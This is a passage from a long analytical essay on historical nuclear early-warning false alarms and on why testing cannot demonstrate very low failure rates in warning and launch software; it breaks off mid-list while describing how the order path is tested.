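The difference affects what a repair has to do. Labels and training might be enough if a technician loaded the wrong tape, but if the data took a route through the system that nobody could find, that route might still be there after the retraining. Hartinger nevertheless assured the chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The strongest safeguard, a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, was still on his list of things to do. It was the strongest because simulated data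 cannot reach a live display if nothing connects the two, whether or not anyone has found the original route.

The best-known story about the 9 November alarm may actually describe the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. The aide reported 250 Soviet missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, dates it to 9 November, and the National Security Archive follows him. But the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, close to the time in Gates's account, and the fault that day replaced zeros with twos in three-digit missile counts. The figure of 2,200 resembles that pattern but has a digit too many, and 250 does not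 fit it. Something like the call probably took place, but its date and numbers rest on memory, so the story is weak evidence of how far the November alarm went.

### June 1980 and the line-check messages

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working, since a silent line could mean either that there was no attack or that the line was dead. The designers gave these routine messages the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles, so only those digits distinguished a check from a warning.

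The fault was in a multiplexer, a device that put the main computer's results into message form for transmission. One of its integrated circuits began replacing some of the zeros with twos, in random places and in messages to random command posts. A missile count that should have read 000 might read 002 or 200. The corrupted message was in the right format, came over the right line and contained a believable number, so the receiving computers displayed it as an attack. If the routine messages had used a format with no space for missile numbers, the same fault would probably have garbled a line check and led to a call to a technician.

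At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody saw any sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

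According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change in any pattern that a real attack would follow, and the posts were receiving different reports from the same source. NORAD's own screens were correct throughout, and it had no display of what it was transmitting, so the comparison required a phone call.

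The Pentagon's duty officer set off another alert by calling a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. A conference at that level automatically led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for flight. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

NORAD then tried to find the fault by running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June. Because NORAD was testing on the live system, false attacks again appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines. It was the second time in seven months that a test had caused a false alarm. NORAD switched to its backup computer afterward.

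A smaller false alert on 28 May did not become public until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. NORAD staff later treated it as a forerunner of the June alarms. A command that logged its minor errors might have started looking for the fault six days earlier, with the system disconnected.

Newspapers reported that a 46-cent chip had caused the alarms, which is probably correct but incomplete. In the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), the Pentagon expressed "high confidence" in the diagnosis, and outside experts agreed. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins. Yet in July 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. An intermittent fault can appear in the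 whole system one day and not in a laboratory test a month later, so the chip remains the most likely cause, though it is unproven. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", which newspaper accounts usually leave out. Chips fail in any large system, but this failure looked like a missile attack because of the message format.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD and the Air Force made five main changes:

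- *A separate test facility.* They built a working equivalent of the 427M system in Colorado Springs, with no electrical or physical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, for $16 million. It began work on 29 September 1980, less than a year after the refusal of funds had come to light.
- *A new format.* Routine line checks became ordinary communications tests, with no spaces for missile numbers.
- *Error checks.* New programs traced each message from input to transmission to confirm that nothing had altered it on the way.
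- *A view of outgoing messages.* NORAD's command post gained a display of what it was sending and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.
- *A comparison before the alert.* The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

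One of the error checks, a cyclic redundancy check, catches different errors depending on where in the route the sender calculates it. The sending computer runs all the digits of a message through a fixed calculation and attaches the short result. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The check catches a digit changed by a faulty circuit only if the sender did the calculation before the message reached that circuit. Otherwise, the result matches the false numbers and the receiver accepts them. Engineers therefore have to test the check by corrupting messages at each point along the route.

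Most of these changes improve negative control, the assurance against acting without cause. Waiting for a commander's release and comparing two displays may also weaken positive control, because both take time and submarine-launched missiles might leave only minutes to get the bombers off the ground. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO reported how much delay the new steps added to a real warning. An operational test would have to measure that delay.

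The investigation also found faults that had not caused any alarm. Technicians checked more than 400 circuits, with over 3,000 wires, and corrected errors in both the wiring and its documentation. So at least some of the equipment did not match its drawings, a basic verification failure that acceptance checks could have caught.

The 427M system returned to normal operation on 6 November 1980. The following May, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, testified to the House Committee on Government Operations that it had since performed "without flaw". This was encouraging but weak evidence that the repairs had worked. If errors occurred at random two or three times a year, as NORAD had estimated, even an unrepaired system would have had roughly a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of running for those six months without one.

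GAO was less satisfied. Its acting head called the NORAD situation "very close to critical" at a hearing the day before DeLauer's, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* (1981). Hartinger defended the system and pointed to the improvements.

### False events after the repairs

Four years later, GAO's head returned to Congress and testified that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped" (Bowsher 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). He gave no public count, and part of his evidence was for a closed session. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair also found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alert measures. If both are right, the repairs may have done more to contain errors than to prevent them. That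 would still be a real improvement, but without published counts from before and after the repairs, outsiders cannot tell how large.

Bowsher also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so the same sensor readings could lead to different assessments of an attack. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 and resolved about half of the differences by 1985. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) said that the remaining differences might cause "momentary confusion" about the size of an attack. That may understate the problem. In June 1980 officers dismissed the false data partly because the command posts disagreed with one another. If the posts also disagree in normal operation, disagreement is a much less reliable sign of a fault, and during a real attack it might lead officers to dismiss a correct warning.

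Fixing such differences was slow because the 427M software combined missile warning, air defence and other functions on the same processor, so a change to one could disturb another. The Air Force acknowledged in 1984 that many changes took 18 to 24 months and that the design "unnecessarily" increased their risk. Such a design also makes testing more expensive, because engineers have to retest functions they did not mean to change.

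The question of early acceptance arose again when the Air Force bought replacements for the communications equipment that had failed in 1980. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988) urged the Air Force not to accept the first unit until the contractor had corrected its deficiencies and the whole unit had undergone continuous, end-to-end testing against its specification. The Air Force accepted it anyway. The following September, GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that the hardware still failed to meet 12 specifications and that formal testing was not planned until July 1990. The Air Force itself had identified 29 critical deficiencies across the five programmes to modernise the warning system and had yet to resolve them. GAO later recorded that a Pentagon review board had allowed the work to go ahead in October 1989.

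The 1989 case only partly resembles that of 1979, when the Air Force used an unfinished system for live warnings. In 1989 it took delivery of equipment, and GAO did not report that the equipment was carrying live warnings before its tests. Formal testing finished early, in February 1990, and the Air Force closed all 12 items, though GAO did not record whether it had corrected each one or left it as it was. The main drawback of accepting the equipment early may have been weaker bargaining power, since a contractor that has already delivered has less reason to hurry repairs, even if it has promised to make them for free.

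### Thule, Serpukhov-15 and the Norwegian rocket

In three other well-known false alarms, sensors detected real signals that were misidentified.

In October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up "echoes from the moon". The National Security Archive, drawing on a secret official history, confirms that the echoes generated a report of a missile attack and that officers quickly recognised it as false. A radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to one of those, the moon appears to be a few thousand kilometres away and rising over the horizon, much like a missile.

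The radar had been in service for only about a week, so it had probably operated through few moonrises. Popular accounts add that the computer reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and that NORAD's Canadian deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and was told New York, an unlikely place for him to be during a Soviet attack. Khrushchev was in fact at the United Nations that autumn, but the rest of the exchange is better treated as anecdote. Engineers afterwards changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

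Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, that radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the system. By his own account he was only about half certain.

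The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket would appear against black space rather than sunlit clouds. Investigators reportedly concluded that the sun, a satellite and high clouds had lined up in a way that defeated this precaution. Engineers reportedly rewrote the software that filtered out reflected sunlight.

Officers probably knew that the system was generally unreliable. Petrov said that it had been rushed into service while still "raw", and the programme had struggled for years to keep its satellites working. The system had been on full duty for only about a year. This evidence does not show that anyone knew about this particular fault before the system entered service, and the Soviet test records that might settle the question are not public.

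Accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war go further than the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would normally have waited for radars to confirm the attack. His report removed one reason for alarm at a very tense time, but nobody knows what the leadership would have done without it.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that rose like a submarine-launched missile and passed a warning up the chain of command. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The operators then saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

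The launch, the advance notice and Yeltsin's statement are well established, but the common claim that he came within minutes of ordering a nuclear strike is not. Some specialists on Russian forces think that accounts of the incident have come to exaggerate the danger. The radar seems to have worked properly, since the large rocket was real. The fault was in an office procedure, and the governments concerned have reportedly tightened the way they pass on launch notices.

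### Which faults a test could have caught

| Alarm | Underlying fault | A test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Echoes from the moon appeared to be nearby objects | Running the radar through several moonrises before connecting it to the command posts |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated data could reach live displays | Trying to push harmless, clearly marked data from the test side to the live side |
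| NORAD, June 1980 | One wrong digit turned a line check into an attack warning | Deliberately changing digits in outgoing messages and watching the receiving displays |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds looked like rocket motors | A long trial at every season and satellite position, with no link to commanders |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | An official notice did not reach the radar crews | Sending a practice notice and asking the crews whether it had arrived |

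The June 1980 fault was arguably the most preventable of the false alarms. No tester could have predicted which chip would fail, but an engineer could have worked out in an afternoon what would happen if any part of the system changed a zero to a two, and the answer would have been the same whatever the cause. GAO judged both the November 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable.

The November fault would have been harder to find by testing. A team that tried to push marked data into the live display might have found the route, but NORAD's investigators spent four months looking for it even after they knew it existed. A clean result would not have proved that the test and live sides were separate. Physically separating them was the better answer, since testing would then only have to confirm that no cable connected them.

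The obvious way to catch false alarms caused by the moon or by sunlight on clouds is to run a new system alongside the old one, sending its output only to engineers, until it has encountered most natural conditions. A month would cover the phases of the moon. Sunlight, clouds and orbits combine in many more ways, and the Soviet satellites had been on duty for about a year before one such combination caused a false alarm, so a year-long trial might have missed the problem. GAO made the general point about the Soviet training launch of March 1980, saying that such an event could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

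Other failures depend on circumstances that testers can only partly recreate. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. An exercise that mixed false data with a simulated attack would probably be worth running, but the participants would know that it was an exercise.

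A country can test its own warning system but not the other side's reaction, and no one has tested the American and Soviet systems together. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet duty officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then detect. He would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards like the American ones.

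### Surviving past alarms

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, but people had caught the error, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly". Brown likewise told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible mistake.

This view has some merit. The bombers did not take off, and several more decisions separated starting an engine from releasing a weapon. Hundreds of suspicious signals had led to only four high-level conferences, and none had reached the president. To show that a single chip nearly destroyed the world, one would have to explain how all of those later steps would have failed.

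But "no chance" doesn't follow from a run of successes. Suppose officers had one chance in 200 of badly misjudging each of the 147 possible threats the senators counted. They would still have had about an even chance of making no serious mistakes, although at that rate they would make one about every two years. A longer record would narrow the range of possible risks, but only if its alarms were about as difficult to judge as future ones.

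Most of the known false alarms were easy to recognize as false. In June 1980, the displayed missile counts jumped at random while the sensors showed nothing. Scott Sagan argues that the same false data might have had worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles then. The alarm would also have been harder to dismiss if the faulty chip had sent every command post the same steadily rising count. Petrov's alarm was more difficult to judge, and he was about half certain that it was false.

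The record is also incomplete, and its gaps tend to make the risk look smaller. NORAD did not log equipment errors before June 1980, and the public did not learn of the May alert for 32 years. Soviet alarms are known mainly because a few retired officers chose to talk about them. If any of these alarms had ended in a nuclear war, probably nobody would be compiling a list of them, so the list would contain only alarms that did not lead to war, whether the risk had been high or low.

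People can also learn the wrong lesson from a false alarm that ends safely. Marshall Shulman, an adviser to the US secretary of state, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Sagan similarly criticises defence officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of asking why one small fault could spread so far through the system.

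The system that passed these tests has also changed. NORAD has replaced the computers and crews of 1980, and Blair argued that one of the old safeguards had already begun to weaken in the late 1970s, when American war plans added the option of launching before explosions had confirmed an attack. In nearly all of these cases, people ended the alarm by comparing the computer's report with another sensor, a telephone call, or their own idea of how a war would start. The past record is therefore some evidence about warning systems that include such people and give them time to make the comparison, but not about automated launch systems.

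## How much testing would prove a low failure rate

A long run without a false alarm is some evidence that a warning system is safe, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) start from this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper on software that controls aircraft, runs reactors or arms nuclear warheads.

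A clean record over n tests would be surprising if the failure probability p were large, but it doesn't show that p is zero. Testers conventionally rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit, which solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

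Suppose a program checks launch messages for errors. To support a claim that it accepts at most one in a million garbled messages, testers must send it about 3 million of them and see it reject every one. At a tenth of a second each, the test would take three and a half days.

The same rule applies to failures over time, with years in place of trials. To support a claim that an automated launch system would issue at most one false launch order in 1,000 years, testers need about 3,000 years of operation without one. This target is not especially strict, because if all nine nuclear-armed states ran systems that only just met it, they would together issue a false launch order about every 110 years on average.

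Tests are much better at showing that a system is unreliable than that it is reliable. A program that fails once in a million trials on average has only about a 0.1% chance of failing in its first thousand, so even one failure that early is strong evidence that the true failure rate is higher.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. Calculating that probability requires starting with some belief about the system and updating it on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do this for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge. For that observer, a system that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of failing in the next ten. They also consider someone who wants even odds of a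 million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. That person must already believe the system has those odds before the test begins, because the test adds almost no evidence.

### What counts as a clean trial

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, the inputs are realistic and the software stays the same throughout. Each of these assumptions is hard to meet for launch-related systems.

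Replaying one recorded rocket launch a million times provides little more evidence of a program's failure rate than replaying it once. Running many copies at once can have the same drawback. Three thousand copies of a warning program would accumulate 3,000 years of operation in twelve months. But if they all took data from the same satellites, that data would contain the same clouds and sunlight, and the test would provide little more evidence than running one copy for a year.

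Littlewood and Strigini point out that test inputs have to resemble, statistically, what the program will meet in service. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment into a figure for another. Every day without an attack is a realistic trial of whether the system raises a false alarm, but testers can't make the days go by faster. These trials are also realistic only up to a point, because a system like Perimeter is off in peacetime and would operate only in a crisis. Testers can simulate thousands of attacks in a day to see whether the system misses any, but they have no real attack to copy.

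Strictly, each change to the software also sets the count back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run of the program. If engineers update a warning program every year, no version gets more than one clean year, which gives an upper limit of three failures a year. Nobody would discard all the earlier experience after a small change, but engineers have to judge how much of it still counts, because the formula doesn't cover this.

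### Why the last faults take so long to find

Littlewood and Strigini had test data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for nearly twelve times as long, 74,364 units, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

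This is probably because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find and removing them makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Early progress in removing faults can make the remaining work look easier than it is. Butler and Finelli looked at an experimental program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a typical aviation target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

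An exception that matters for launch orders is software that handles few inputs in service but can be tested on many inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to the first failure in a system that just met the billion-flight target, assuming each test took a tenth of a second. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, and one that handles a single input a day would need 1.3 years. Establishing a 95% limit would take three times as long in either case. Software that checks launch messages is probably closer to the once-a-day program, while software that processes satellite data clearly handles inputs at a high rate. Butler and Finelli were cautious about the exception, partly because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

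### How often an alarm would be real

A system with few false alarms can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear attack and a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack on average and about 100 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is:

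0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

The assumed rate of one false alarm every 27 years is optimistic. NORAD's computers sent out three false attack reports within seven months in 1979 and 1980.

Better detection would hardly change the result, because even if the system caught every attack, only 1% of its alarms would be real. To make an alarm as likely to be real as false, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one per million days. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that they had succeeded would take 3 million days without a false alarm, or about 8,200 years.

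The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no test of the equipment can measure. If the daily chance of attack rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from the same system would be about 91% likely to be real. But a crisis might also cause more false alarms, because both sides would be moving forces and watching for smaller signs. If false alarms also became ten times as common, the figure would drop back to about 50%. An officer can weigh all this, at least roughly, when the alarm sounds, but the designers of an automated launch system have to judge it years earlier, when they decide how much evidence will trigger a launch.

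### What a second channel adds

The usual remedy is to require two channels to agree. If each fails once in 1,000 trials and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million trials (0.001 × 0.001). Testers could then run a few thousand trials on each channel and claim a reliability that would take 3 million trials to show directly.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in a shared specification. These common-cause failures happen 10 times in a million. The remaining failures still coincide about once in a million, so the two channels fail together about 11 times in a million. Shared causes account for about 10 of those 11, so making each channel's other failures much rarer or adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely reduce the total.

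If two independent sensors each had the illustrative false-alarm rate, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both would be about 99% likely to be real. If 1% of each sensor's false alarms had a shared cause, that probability would fall to about 49%. Requiring agreement also weakens positive control, because the system misses an attack whenever either sensor misses it. If each sensor missed 1% of attacks, the system would miss about 2%.

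The system's reliability therefore depends on whether the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish that to the level required. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run the programs side by side for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. They might then declare the programs independent and conclude that a system of three voting programs is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

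Software designers had hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, so if their failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were much more common than expected under independence, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Others disputed how much weight such experiments deserved, but later experiments reached the same conclusion.

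This can happen even if the teams don't copy from each other, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. When one program fails on an input, that is a sign that the next may fail on it too. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on 7% of those and never on the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.07%, the same as the experiment's average. But two programs would fail together on 49 inputs in a million, a hundred times as many as if their failures were independent.

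Separately written versions of a program improved reliability in the experiments, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Sensors that detect different things are probably a better choice for warning systems, since sunlight on clouds shouldn't cause a false alarm on radar. The advantage shrinks if the fault is in a program that combines the satellite and radar data.

### How low a number testing can support

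Butler and Finelli concluded that, for the most critical software, engineers could either set a reliability target low enough to test or give up on demonstrating the target by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They accepted that good design, experience with similar programs and a clean test record together justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but not as much as designers were asking for.

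Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear power industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers could support a figure like that with 30,000 failure-free trials, and any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. In civil aviation, certifiers judged software by how carefully its developers had worked, because they had no trustworthy method for quantifying its reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a 2010 industrial safety standard strongly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

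The British approach seems the better model for nuclear command, and it makes it fairly easy to see how much more testing would be needed if people were removed. Suppose the target is again one false launch order in 1,000 years, and officers would catch 99 of every 100 false orders the software produced. The software could then produce one every ten years and still meet the target, and testers would need 30 years of testing without a false order to support that claim. Without the officers, they would need 3,000 years. The 99% is only an assumption, and it would be too high if the officers tended to believe the machine.

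### The dispute over missile-defence software

In the 1980s, computer scientists argued publicly about these limits in relation to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which would have had to work the first time it was used. President Reagan had called in 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The system would have used computers to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, resigned from the programme's panel on battle-management computing. He explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

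Parnas argued that software becomes reliable through use, as people run it in realistic conditions, find the faults and repair them. He recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defence could not be repaired this way, because nobody could test it in a realistic nuclear attack beforehand, and the battle would be over too soon for anyone to correct the program during it. The Soviet Union would also choose the decoys and could change them on the day, so the designers could not know exactly what the software had to recognise.

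Parnas also explained that in most traditional engineering, a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can test a few points and trust the ones in between. A program, however, can work for one input and fail completely for the next, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. He concluded that even if engineers somehow built a defence that worked, they could never be confident that it did.

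The panel Parnas had left became known as the Eastport Study Group. Its members came from industry, government and universities. It answered that the problem was manageable if the programme designed the whole system around it. The system could consist of many loosely connected groups of sensors and weapons, each fighting largely on its own, rather than one tightly coordinated network. Engineers could then test one group thoroughly and infer how the whole would perform. Parnas debated the question in 1985 with Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, and Bowyer (2002) later used their exchange to teach students about safety-critical software.

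The panel was right that smaller, separate parts are easier to test and that one crashed computer would not bring down the rest. But inferring how the whole system would perform from tests of one group depends on the groups failing independently. An unexpected Soviet decoy might have fooled every group at once, because they would all have contained the same assumptions about decoys. Parnas had already written that he had seen systems cope gracefully with failures only when, among other things, the failures were predictable and independent.

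*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the Stanford AI laboratory's computer archive, also replied to Parnas, objecting that no law of computer science makes even the most complex program impossible to verify. This is true, but it doesn't answer his argument. Verification needs a specification people can trust, and Parnas claimed that nobody had the information to write one.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), written at Congress's request, called dependable software for an advanced defence "a formidable challenge" because it would be difficult to test realistically. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The Los Angeles Times reported that such a failure was likely, but the finding meant only that the probability was large enough to take seriously. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the office's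 advisory panel, so the office had heard each side of the argument, although it took sole responsibility for its conclusions. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejected the finding.

Parnas seems to have been right that nobody could be confident the system would work, and less clearly right that nobody could build it. Littlewood and Strigini later pointed out that engineers might achieve extremely high reliability and not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Not knowing might be tolerable in a missile defence, provided nobody had taken extra risks because of it, since a defence that failed would let through missiles that were coming anyway. It is much harder to accept in a launch system, which could itself start a war.

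Warning and launch systems have one advantage over the missile defence of 1985, because much of their software runs every day. Operators see how it handles ordinary rocket launches, bad weather and routine messages, and engineers can fix what goes wrong. Parnas's objection still applies in full to functions that run only during a nuclear attack.

### What a proof can cover

Since nobody can try every input, some engineers use formal verification, in which they write the specification as precise logical statements and prove mathematically that the program satisfies them. A tester might try a million messages and find that the software never sends a launch signal unless two separate modules agree, but a proof can establish this for every possible message.

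Parnas had little hope for formal verification in 1985, when all the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. The US National Academies have since found that it is now practical for at least the critical components of a software system. It still works best on simple designs. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that engineers can formally verify a system only if they design it for verification. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, therefore chose techniques they could describe completely in mathematics over more powerful ones they could assess only by simulation and testing.

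In a nuclear system, the best candidate for a proof is probably a small component that can block a launch, like the simple shut-off device that the Air Force manual suggests placing in front of the weapon. A program that has to recognise missiles in satellite images would be a poor candidate, and not only because of its size.

Suppose the specification requires an alarm whenever a bright infrared source moves in a certain way for a certain number of seconds, and engineers prove that the program raises an alarm in exactly those cases. If sunlit clouds meet that description, the program will falsely report an attack even though it satisfies the specification. Engineers would still have to observe real rockets, clouds and sunlight to validate the specification. They could add a more detailed model of clouds, but then they would have to find out whether the model was accurate. Parnas argued that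 a specification may be wrong or incomplete, and that no one can prove that a program which satisfies it will do what people expected.

Proofs can also contain errors, and Littlewood and Strigini note that finding one gives no information about how often the program fails. A proof holds only if the computer carries out the program's instructions correctly, so it would not have covered the circuit that changed zeros to twos at NORAD in 1980.

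### Injected faults and simulated attacks

Fault injection tests how a system handles broken equipment. Testers change digits, drop messages, cut the power or feed in false sensor readings, and check whether the safeguards respond. This way, they don't have to wait years for a rare fault to happen by itself.

Injecting faults deliberately can shorten the 3,000-year test. Suppose a digit in an outgoing message goes wrong about once a year, and an error check should catch it before it causes a false launch order. Testers inject 3,000 wrong digits, which they could do in an afternoon, and the check catches them all. By the 3/n rule, at most about one wrong digit in 1,000 would get through, so this cause would produce at most about one false order in 1,000 years.

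The saving also depends on the assumptions that someone knows how often the fault really occurs and that the injected faults resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that such an assumption is false and, to be cautious, supposing that the system fails whenever it is. If 1% of the real faults were of a kind that nobody had injected, and all of those got through, there would be a false order about once in 90 years, roughly ten times as often as the testers would have concluded from a perfect result.

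Testers can simulate attacks that they can't stage. Engineers can vary the number of missiles, blind a satellite halfway through, and run the same attack again after a repair. The Strategic Defense Initiative assigned the Air Force to build a National Test-Bed, a network of linked sites that would simulate whole engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Simulation also lets a country test against threats without revealing that it knows about them. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, found that digital models can reduce the number of physical tests that are slow, expensive, dangerous or informative to an adversary. It also warned that the models cannot replace real-world testing of complex phenomena.

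A simulator is also a program with a specification. Three million clean simulated attacks support a failure rate of one in a million only for the attacks that the simulator produces. If the people who wrote the simulator and the people who wrote the warning software share a mistaken idea of what a new missile looks like, the software will pass every time. Running more simulations will not expose this common-cause failure, because the system and its test contain the same mistake. Having a separate team build the simulator should help, although Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to expect too much.

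Real data are the best check on a simulator. Missile tests and space launches give engineers plenty of data on single rockets to compare with their models, and exercises can show how the equipment copes with heavy message traffic. But no recordings exist of a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles in flight and warheads exploding near the sensors. The National Academies make a similar point about cyber security, where defence systems that seldom meet a real adversary have to rely on tests, training and exercises to find their weaknesses.

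## Testing the order path from command post to launch crew

The order path runs from sending an Emergency Action Message to releasing a weapon. It is easier to test than warning software because testers know exactly what a correct order looks like and can send one whenever they want. The American rules for these tests are in U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (SI 526-01). Strategic Command issued the instruction in June 2020 and released parts of it that November to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Nautilus, which listed the document in its online collection in 2025, notes that most of it remains classified.

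In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), quotes the instruction's main passages and argues that the tests may give commanders false confidence. The quotations show what Strategic Command requires, but the instruction alone can't show whether the results mislead anyone.

### From exercise message to simulated release

Strategic Command calls its measure of the order path the reliability of "command and control procedures", or CCP. In the instruction's words, this is "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and then do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The Air Force and Navy have to estimate both the chance that the message arrives and the chance that the crew finishes in time. A complete test follows these steps:

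1. *Transmission.* A command post sends an exercise message in the same format as a real order.
2. *Receipt.* The crew's equipment picks up the message.
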